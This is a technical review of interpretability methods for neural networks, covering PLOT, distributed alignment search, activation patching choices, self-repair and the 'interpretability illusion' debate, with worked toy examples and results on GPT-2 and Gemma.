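PLOT records how the causal model's output changes when each causal variable is swapped, and how the network's output changes when each candidate site is swapped, using the same fixed list of swaps. In the equality example, with AABC as the base and DEFF, DDFF and DDFG as sources, swapping the left equality changes the answer only for the first source, so its record is (1, 0, 0). The record for the right equality is (1, 1, 0). If swapping a site raises the network's probability of "true" by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three sources, the squared distance from the site's record is 0.06 to the left equality's record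 and 0.66 to the right equality's.

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total mismatch. Here it spreads each variable's weight over the candidate sites, and the mismatch between a variable and a site is larger if their records differ more. PLOT then keeps the sites with the most weight and swaps them together. It uses a second set of pairs to choose how many sites to keep and how strongly to apply the swap, and a third set to measure the IIA. In a large model, PLOT can first choose a layer and then repeat the process within that layer.

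PLOT requires no gradient descent, but it needs a runnable causal model and a list of candidate sites. It assumes that the right sites have recognisable effects when swapped individually. Chang and colleagues tested it on hierarchical equality, on the carries in a small network that adds four-bit binary numbers, and on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They also used PLOT to choose the layer or time step and then ran DAS there. For the last two tasks, the table shows the best version of PLOT that uses no learned rotation.

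| Task | PLOT alone | DAS where PLOT points | DAS everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 99.3%, 4 seconds | not tested | 99.7%, 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 99.1%, 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 89.6%, 510 minutes |

On the multiple-choice task, PLOT and full DAS compare very differently on the two variables, which the averages don't show. For the position of the correct option, PLOT alone scored 76.4 per cent and DAS 92.2 per cent. For the letter of the answer, PLOT scored 95.8 per cent and DAS 87.0 per cent. PLOT can help a researcher decide where to look with little compute, but one interested in an intermediate step, such as the option's position, would still want to run DAS in the places PLOT identifies.

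The equality result also weakens the original case against looking for variables in neurons. PLOT used no rotation on that task. In one run it selected six of the network's 48 neurons for the left equality and five for the right, and scored 99.6 per cent. The direct search in the 2023 experiment, which reached 60 per cent, had tried only neurons numbered consecutively within a layer, so some of the advantage of DAS there may have come from being compared with such a limited search.

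### Learning from the model's own answers

All these methods need a causal model that computes the correct answer after every swap, but for many questions nobody can write one. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the training procedure uses only the causal model's final answers. With their method, the researcher instead supplies a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for which answer should follow a swap.

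In one of their examples, the base is a question about the colour of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. The variable is the position of the correct option, and the list is the four labels in order. If the fourth option is correct in the source question, the swapped run should answer A under the rule. The researcher doesn't need to know which option is correct in either question, because the method takes this from the model. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05, these are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, which gives 82 per cent for the second position and 6 per cent for each of the others. The percentages measured in this way on the source become the target for the swapped base.

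The rest of the method works much like DAS. Gradient descent finds a subspace that makes the swapped run match the target, while the model's weights stay fixed. Muratore and Mathis paired the prompts at random instead of using a prepared list of base and source inputs.

The MIB benchmark is a shared set of tasks for comparing such methods. On its position variable, the new method's subspaces scored 92 per cent at the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 93 per cent for DAS. Both scored 91 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. On the carry in two-digit addition, the new method scored 46 per cent in Gemma, compared with 35 for DAS, and 64 per cent in Llama, compared with 65. But the published DAS results came from less training on fewer prompts, and the two methods performed about equally well when the researchers gave them the same data and training. The new method's advantage is therefore that the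 researcher has to supply less.

The method depends on a short list of possible answers and on a model whose probabilities clearly favor some over others. On RAVEL, a set of questions about facts such as a city's country or language, the model's probabilities were more spread out, and DAS did better for every variable. How much work the method saves also varies. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list consists of 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so the researcher still has to solve the problem.

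An experiment with school science questions shows why the model's own answers can make a better training target than the correct ones. When a network makes mistakes, a causal model that always gives the correct answer partly describes the task rather than the network. Gemma answered about 80 per cent of the training questions correctly. In 111 of the test pairs, it answered the source question wrongly, so a swap that transferred its actual choice should have produced the same wrong choice on the base question. This happened in 85.9 per cent of those pairs with a subspace trained on the model's answers, and in 72.1 per cent with one trained on correct answers.

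### Success on unseen swaps

If a researcher picks a site by hand and a swap there succeeds, the explanation's prediction was correct. DAS instead picks the site by optimizing for success on the training pairs, so a high score on those pairs may only mean that the activation contained enough directions for one to push the output the right way. DAS can find such directions even in large networks with random weights. Choosing the best layer, position or run is a further round of selection, so the explanation can only be tested on pairs that played no part in any of these choices.

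*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a language model. The researchers trained each rotation on 1,024 pairs, compared runs on another 256 and tested the best run on 64 more. Although each learned subspace took up more than half of the 4,096 dimensions, the swap produced the predicted answer on 1 of the 64 pairs in one version and 8 in the other. The carry may still be somewhere in the model, since this strict test required the whole answer to be right. In Muratore and Mathis's addition task, the score at one layer of Gemma was 46 per cent when the whole answer had to match, but 71 per cent when they checked only which of the two listed sums the model preferred.

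Success on new pairs is stronger evidence when those pairs differ more from the training pairs. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option on questions with capital letters as labels. With lowercase labels, every learned subspace, including one from DAS, scored 100 per cent. But when the base question had digits as labels and the source had the original letters, the model's answer to the base question followed the source in fewer than half the pairs, although it answered 95 per cent of the digit questions correctly without a swap. The model apparently relied on more than the learned subspace for the digit questions, and testing more questions with letters would not have revealed this.

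Testing on a varied set of new pairs still misses some mistakes. BERT's pair of word identities would look like an entailment variable on any number of new sentences. A swap can also change the output through a dormant pathway, a route through the network that is inactive on normal inputs, and can do so as reliably on new pairs as on old ones.

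## Choices in the experiment that change the result

Many swap experiments on language models replace all the activations at a layer or token position, or the whole output of an attention head, instead of a learned subspace. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head selects which earlier positions to read and what to copy from them. Replacing whole activations avoids fitting a direction to the training pairs, but the researcher still has to choose which run to alter, what to copy into it and how to measure the effect. These choices can change which parts of the network look important.

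Much of the evidence comes from one task, in which the early language model GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and describes three attention heads, called name movers, that help write the correct name to the output. An earlier group, the S-inhibition heads, largely determines what the name movers copy.

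### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

To find the parts that produce "Mary", a researcher needs a second, altered prompt that leads to another answer. Copying activations from the normal run into the altered run shows which of them bring "Mary" back. Copying in the opposite direction shows which of them make "Mary" disappear. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two experiments are not mirror images. Suppose that component C drives the output and takes its input from A and B, which both hold 1 in the normal run and 0 in the altered run:

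| Swap | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the altered run | No change | "Mary" returns |
| Break A in the normal run | "Mary" disappears | No change |

B behaves like A, while swapping C works in both directions. A researcher who only restores would therefore miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only breaks would miss them in the OR circuit. Averaging over both directions hides this difference, because the hypothesis that A alone holds C's value would score 50 per cent in either circuit.

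Running both experiments is enough to find every part of these two circuits, but not of every circuit. Suppose the output is the majority value of three binary components. When all three agree, changing one never changes the output in either direction, although the three together determine it. The researcher has to swap two of them together to see an effect.

Restoring also favours the later parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When the altered prompt is random words, breaking finds the head, the neuron and both words. Restoring finds only the neuron, because its activation from the normal run already includes the results of the earlier steps. A researcher can recover those steps with path patching,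 which lets a swap affect only one chosen later component.

Even a complete set of one-at-a-time swaps can leave the interaction between two parts open. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain this with a part A whose output feeds a part B. Swapping A makes B recompute, while swapping B leaves A at its normal value. Say that B = 2A + 1 and that A is normally 1, which makes B normally 3. Every swap of A alone then leaves B − 2A − 1 at zero, and every swap of B alone leaves A − 1 at zero. The researcher could therefore add any multiple of

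$$(A-1)(B-2A-1)$$

to the output that an explanation predicts, and it would fit the results exactly as well as before. Setting both parts at once separates the two explanations. With A at 2 and B held at 3, the product is −2.

When connections are linear, like this one, and explanations are limited to cubic polynomials, swapping one part at a time leaves 30 per cent of the dimensions of the space of explanations untested if there are two parts, and 71 per cent if there are five. Connections in real models aren't exactly linear, and in 185 runs across three language models, swapping one part at a time always gave some evidence about the interaction. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction's mean-square effect was more than ten times larger when Kadu and colleagues swapped both parts at once.

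The direct check is to measure B's effect, change A, and measure B's effect again. With an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B, the effect changed by only 2.6 per cent of its typical size in the median run, and the changes were also small on 24 new prompts. In this circuit, the single measurement of B's effect still held after A changed. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because they could not determine how it compares with control heads.

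### Another prompt or noise

The altered run can use another real prompt, or the normal prompt with random noise added to the starting activations of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two. Their replacement prompt changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. In normal runs, the name mover heads gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. The replacement prompt kept this pattern with the names swapped, but noise on the same token split the heads' attention, with 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. The noise removed the information and also disrupted the heads that use it.

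In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the choice between noise and a replacement prompt changed how important parts of the model appeared. On a scale where 0 is the altered run and 1 is the normal run, restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the model's preference for the right name back to 1.04 with the replacement prompt, but only to 0.49 with noise. Noise also made one early head that helps with the task appear to harm it. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, the layers that stood out most had two to five times as much effect with noise as with replacement prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement prompts gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement prompts because they keep the model's activations within their normal range, but they don't conclude that results from noise are false.

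As with the Colosseum prompts, the choice of real prompt matters. Changing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while changing both names at their first mention revealed all three with almost every technique. A researcher can guard against this by repeating the experiment with several prompts, each altered in a different way. As Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, "The counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent", so their benchmark fixes the altered input for every example.

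Some experiments set the activation to zero or to its average instead of using a second prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of true and false statements to put these interventions and swaps on one scale. A neuron's normal value counts as +1, its value on the opposite statement as −1, and the midpoint, which carries no information about the difference, as 0. A swap from the opposite statement is always at −1. The position of a zero or an average varies from prompt to prompt, so a researcher who sets several parts to zero and compares the damage may have altered some of them much more than others.

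### Accuracy, probability and logit difference

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each one and divides by the sum of the results. Suppose that on the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" has a logit of 6, and "Paris" and 100 other tokens each have a logit of 0. The table shows three possible effects of a swap from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

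| Effect of the swap | Paris minus Rome | Probability of "Paris" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | −6 | 0.2% | Rome |
| Raises "Paris" by 4 | −2 | 9.8% | Rome |
| Lowers "Rome" by 4 | −2 | 0.9% | Rome |
| Raises "Paris" by 7 | +1 | 68.5% | Paris |

Accuracy counts only the top answer, so it doesn't register either of the swaps that close two thirds of the gap. Probability does register them, but by an amount that depends on what else has changed. Adding 3 to the score for "Paris" raises its probability by 3.6 percentage points if nothing else has changed, and by 58.7 points if another part of the model has already added 4.

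The difference between the two logits avoids both problems, but it can change in the same way whether a swap raises the score for "Paris" or only lowers the score for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the other measures but still advise looking at each answer's score separately. In the table, these would show that one swap left the score for "Paris" unchanged.

Measuring effects by probability can also hide a part of the model completely. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's altered runs, that name had an average probability of only 3 per cent, so restoring either head could lower it by at most 3 points, and one of the two didn't stand out. Both stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference, which has no such floor.

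In MIB, Mueller and colleagues followed the recommendation to use logit differences, while conceding that no measure is perfect. They also used two scores for proposed circuits. One rewards a method for finding parts that help the model do the task, and the other rewards it for finding every part with a strong effect, including those that make the model worse at the task.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only whether the network gives the predicted answer, so a swap that moves it most of the way there scores the same as one that has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy measures better for confirming an explanation than for searching for one. Reporting the logit difference alongside IIA shows whether the failures were near misses, though a rescaled version of the logit difference has been part of a dispute over dormant pathways.

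### Swapping a whole state

Replacing the whole activation at a position transfers all the information there together. At the last position after the last layer, the experiment can then succeed automatically, because copying that activation from the Eiffel Tower run always produces "Paris", however the model arrived at it. A pair like AABC and DEFF avoids this problem. Its predicted answer differs from both runs' own answers, so copying the final activation doesn't produce it.

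Liang, Jin and Pan (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, 2026) ran such a test on looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly so that longer problems can get more computation. Each problem gave a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. With ordinary facts, the relations "author" and "birthplace" would lead from a novel to a person and then to a town.

One model keeps the current entity at the position where it later reads its answer, so swapping the activation there might simply copy an answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the whole activation with one from another problem (the source) and left the relations in the original problem (the base) unchanged. If the activation carried the source's current entity, the model should apply the base's next relation to it. At the fourteenth step it did so in 95 per cent of cases, although its training had never gone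 beyond 11 steps.

The activation could also carry information other than the entity. In a second looped model, Liang and colleagues swapped in the activation from a source that had reached the same entity by a different route. This should have changed nothing, but the probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.745 to 0.344. It fell to 0.038 when the source had a different entity, so more than half of the larger drop can occur without any change in the variable. Researchers who swap whole states can measure this side effect with a source that has the same value, but not with a randomly chosen one.

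The activation also carried information about how recently the model had computed the entity. Five passes later, the researchers could still read the correct entity from the activation 97 per cent of the time. But when they copied this older activation into a later position, the model gave the predicted next entity a probability of only 0.038, compared with 0.650 when they copied a fresh one. Adding the average difference between fresh and old activations raised the probability to 0.698. A researcher who tried only the older activation would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the entity stored there. These models have only three layers and solve artificial puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large language models. But the residual streams of large language models also hold many things at once, so the same problem could arise there.

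When an experiment swaps several neighbouring layers together, a high peak reflects the combined effect of the whole window of layers and may not point to any one layer in it. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first.

### Compensation by other parts

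Altering a real cause may have little effect on the output because later parts of the model can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced one attention layer's output with values from other prompts, and a later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution to the answer. Some late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, these two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score. Other researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training, but this model was trained without it.

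Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

where the direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to the correct token's score. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Comparing the two changes is therefore a simple check for compensation.

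The amount of self-repair after a head was removed varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining components have a larger effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

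Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that nothing switches on when a part fails. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They moved these neurons along their scale from +1 to −1 and measured what later parts contributed to the judgement. If λ is the position on the scale, each later part's contribution was close to a straight line:

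$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −1. The part contributes 0 in the normal run, where λ is 1. It contributes 1 when the signal is removed and 2 when the signal is reversed. It looks like a backup that has switched on, although it follows the same rule in all three cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Lines fitted to three positions on the scale predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each part's range. The researchers had selected parts connected to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ in other parts, and a gentle curve could fit five points as well as a line does. Other researchers can use partial-strength swaps to check whether a part switches on in response to the swap or always opposes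 the signal. The output of a part that switches on should stay flat and then jump, while the output of one that always opposes the signal should change steadily.

Something similar happens in models without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, layers partly reverse what the layer just before them added, and that the correction grows roughly in proportion to that addition. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, which is a reason to be cautious about applying results from GPT-2 small to newer models.

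Tests of one part at a time can miss a backup, whether it is dormant or balanced at zero. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small changes its preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a normal value of 2.57. Removing the eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single parts in the intact model can give identical results for a fully dormant backup and a part that does nothing.

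To fix this, they measured each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing. They then removed the name movers again but held the heads they had found at their normal outputs, so those heads could not compensate. This time the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply.

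## When a successful swap uses a pathway the network does not

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions along which a swap changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the network may not use those directions in ordinary runs. The swap may instead work through a dormant pathway, which ordinary inputs never activate. They called this an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected both the name and much of the evidence.

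### Combining two directions that do nothing

A swap along a direction changes the output only if two conditions hold. The base and source activations must differ along that direction, and later parts of the network must respond to the change. A direction that carries a causal variable meets both conditions, but so can a mixture of two directions that each meet only one:

- Along a *disconnected* direction, activations differ between inputs, but nothing later in the network responds.
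- Along a *dormant* direction, later parts would respond to a change, but ordinary inputs all give the same value.

Swapping along either one alone does nothing. Let u be a disconnected direction and d a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let v = (u + d)/√2. If the source and base activations differ by δ along u and by nothing along d, they differ by δ/√2 along v. Swapping along v therefore gives

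$$h' = h_b + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\,v = h_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\delta}{2}\,d$$

Only the change along d has an effect, and it moves the activation to a value that no ordinary input produces. If v makes an angle α with u, the change along d is δ cos α sin α, which is largest when α is 45 degrees. A search for larger effects will therefore favour an equal mixture of u and d.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the weights out are (0, 2, 1). An input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows swaps from a source of 5 into a base of 1.

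| What the researcher swaps | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole hidden state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the third row, the source and base differ by 4 in the first unit, so the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units. The second unit has an outgoing weight of 2, so adding 2 to it raises the output by 4. The output is now 5, as it would be for an input of 5, although the third unit still holds 1.

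For every pair, swapping from x′ into x along (1, 1, 0) sets the second unit to (x′ − x)/2 and the output to 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The IIA is 100 per cent for both this direction and the third unit, so no choice of base and source can separate the two explanations. The problem is visible only inside the network, where the swap moves the second unit away from its usual value of 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with such off-distribution activations more generally.

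### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues expected to find such unused pathways in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP expands the residual stream into a larger set of hidden neurons, then multiplies their activations by an output matrix and adds the result back to the stream. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons produce 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected from the MLP's output.

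Suppose an early attention head writes a signal to the residual stream and a later head reads it. The MLPs between them also read the residual stream, so their neuron activations will usually change when the signal changes. Their output matrices can write in any direction, including the one the later head reads. Each of these MLPs should therefore contain a disconnected direction and a dormant one to combine, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

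The researchers tested this on the Mary and John task, known as indirect object identification. According to an earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, produce a signal at the last token about whether the repeated name came first or second, and this signal steers the name movers in later layers.

Makelov and colleagues paired prompts that began "Then, Mary and John" with prompts that began "Then, John and Mary" but were otherwise the same. John is the repeated name in both, so the correct answer is always "Mary", but the position signal is reversed. Swapping only that signal should make the name movers attend to "John". They used DAS to learn one direction among the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Both are between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found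 that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task.

The main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). If g is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}$$

An FLDD of 0 means the swap left the gap unchanged, and a negative value means the swap widened it in favour of the right name. At 100 per cent the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely. The table gives the average FLDD and the share of swaps after which the model answered with the wrong name.

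| What the researchers swapped | FLDD | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part read by the name movers | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP closed nearly half the gap, while swapping every neuron in it slightly widened the gap. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect the output by itself, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture predicted by the algebra. In ordinary runs, the MLP's output to the residual stream depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the swap, this dependence was strong and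 reversed.

The residual-stream direction held up much better. Every part of the residual stream can affect something later, so the researchers split this direction into the part that the three main name movers read and the part they do not. The part they read kept most of the effect. The whole direction was also close to the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the S-inhibition heads made a contribution along it that depended on name order. DAS had therefore found a genuine variable in the residual stream, while the direction it found in the other location used a dormant pathway.

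Testing on unseen names, objects, places and sentence templates did not expose the MLP direction. A larger subspace didn't help either. With 100 dimensions, the MLP swap reached an FLDD of 62 per cent and flipped 13 per cent of answers. These figures fell to 17 and 2 per cent when the researchers split every direction into its two parts and swapped each part separately, using its own value from the source. A difference along a disconnected part could then no longer cause a change along a dormant one.

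### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, learning a separate direction for each pair of facts. Swapping along one of these directions in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". Swapping along only the connected part of the direction, or swapping the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

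This resembles a method called ROME, with which Meng and colleagues rewrite facts by changing an MLP's output matrix W. The edit adds a simple matrix built from two vectors, a and b. The table compares what it adds to the MLP's output, for an activation h, with what a swap along v adds:

| Intervention | Added to the MLP's output |
|---|---|
| ROME edit | (b · h) a |
| Swap along v | (v · (h_s − h_b)) W v |

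A swap along one direction in an MLP's activations and a ROME edit both take a single number from the neurons' activations and add that amount of a fixed direction to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues prove that for any such swap, there is an edit with exactly the same effect on the MLP's output at the swapped token. The reverse is only approximately true. In layers 20 to 35, a slightly more general version of a swap closely imitated ROME edits. But when they removed the swap's disconnected part, the new fact's score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means complete success.

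This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can rewrite a fact by editing layers where activation patching gives no evidence that the model stores it. An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway. This isn't a flaw in the edit, since an edit is meant to change the model, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the original fact was stored.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues accept that swaps can have these effects, but argue that the diagnostic also flags directions that everyone considers genuine. In the toy network, the obvious true direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the connected part from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of the effect disappears. The third unit would therefore be an illusion by the standard applied to the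 MLP direction.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its original length. The square of that length is 0.2, so the swap transfers only a fifth of the difference. Makelov and colleagues instead rescale that part to length 1. The swap then gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but mistakenly say that it would increase the loss.

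Even so, the toy network supports their wider point. Neither version of the test can distinguish the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0), from the true one. With rescaling, the illusory direction also passes, with an output of 5. Only one line in this network's hidden space affects the output, so every direction that has any effect has the same connected part after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the true direction's 1.8.

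Wu and colleagues think the pathway the swap uses may not be distinct from the one the network uses. The toy network can be described as computing x − x + x, in which two copies of the input cancel and a third reaches the output. The earlier table shows these three contributions. Swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and swapping the third unit raises it by 4. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. Calling the third unit the true pathway assumes that individual units are the right parts for an explanation.

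They also make a more general argument. Some directions in a set of neurons are disconnected, meaning that later layers ignore them, and there is no reason to expect the differences between inputs to avoid these directions. A genuine variable can therefore differ along a disconnected direction too, so finding a disconnected part in a learned direction proves little.

Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result in GPT-2 a failed search. Without a swap, the model answers correctly about 92 per cent of the time, and swaps along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers. In their own replication, the best residual-stream direction had an IIA of 70 per cent and the best MLP direction had an IIA of 4 per cent. On this view DAS gave the right result, since nobody would take an IIA of 4 per cent as evidence that the MLP carries the position signal.

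They argue that FLDD made this failure look like a success. If a swap reduces the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50 per cent, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. But GPT-2 starts much further from even. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and a 46.7 per cent decrease would reduce that ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a signal, so a component that closes half the gap is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

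The fact experiment is weaker because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a test can support only the causal model "give the source's answer". The name experiment doesn't have this problem because its test used unseen names and templates.

### What remains of the dispute

The algebra shows that perfect behaviour under swaps is compatible with more than one account of how a network works. Wu and colleagues don't dispute this, and they would regard a well-established case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That view is reasonable if the researcher claims only that later layers would respond to a certain change. But the whole-MLP swap is strong evidence against the claim that the network sends the position signal through the MLP in ordinary runs.

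That swap also shows how GPT-2 differs from the toy network. The toy network's hidden layer carries the signal, and the dispute is over how to divide it up. In GPT-2, the signal can bypass the MLP through the residual stream. A defender of the MLP direction would have to say that the MLP contains one signal and a second that almost exactly cancels it.

Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely because, by their argument, every MLP between two communicating heads would contain such a pair of signals, whatever it has learned. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and repeated the search, they found a direction with an even larger effect. The MLP's position in the network therefore seems to matter more than its learned weights. Real components sometimes work against each other, as with the GPT-2 heads that lower the correct name's score, so this argument can't rule out cancellation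 in a particular layer.

The evidence from GPT-2 supports Makelov and colleagues' account of the mechanism and Wu and colleagues' claim that the damage was limited. A researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. It is still unclear whether swaps with a high IIA can also depend on dormant pathways.

### Later tests of how common it is

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which swaps depended on them. One task was to continue prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS could use pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on this task got more than half their effect from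 those pathways. DAS will therefore use such pathways when they are available and strong, and can get the right answer that way.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps showed signs of depending on unusual activity later in the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen trained DAS to change whether a verb was singular or plural, but barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30 per cent of the successes at the final token then appeared to depend on such activity. An unrestricted search has less need to rely on it, so the 30 per cent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary uses of DAS.

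The low figures also depend on what the test can detect. Liu and Chen repeat each successful swap while holding later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect disappears. When single neurons leave their normal range, a swap that used a planted pathway ranks higher on this measure than one that didn't 82 to 100 per cent of the time. When every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual, this falls to between 39 and 70 per cent in the three larger models, where chance is 50. A more elaborate version of the test detects only some of these cases.

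Such a swap doesn't always need a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes swaps that combine a direction that separates inputs by one property with a direction the network already uses for another. In its hypothetical example, an English language model has an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. Mixing this neuron with the direction for singular and plural could make a swap from "the woman" into "the man" change the next verb from "is" to "are". Gender would then appear to determine the verb's number, although the model has no such rule.

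This example is easier to call an error than the toy network, because the explanation is false about ordinary English sentences. It also shows why researchers should include swaps that leave the variable unchanged. Copying from one singular sentence about a woman into another would leave the answer at "is", while the false explanation predicts "are". Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear alignment maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

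Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how much of a learned direction's effect the network itself produces. They compare that effect with the effect of swapping the whole residual-stream activation at the same place, which involves no training. In the toy network, the three perpendicular directions have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the whole state's effect of 4. The effects of perpendicular parts also add up approximately in real networks, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

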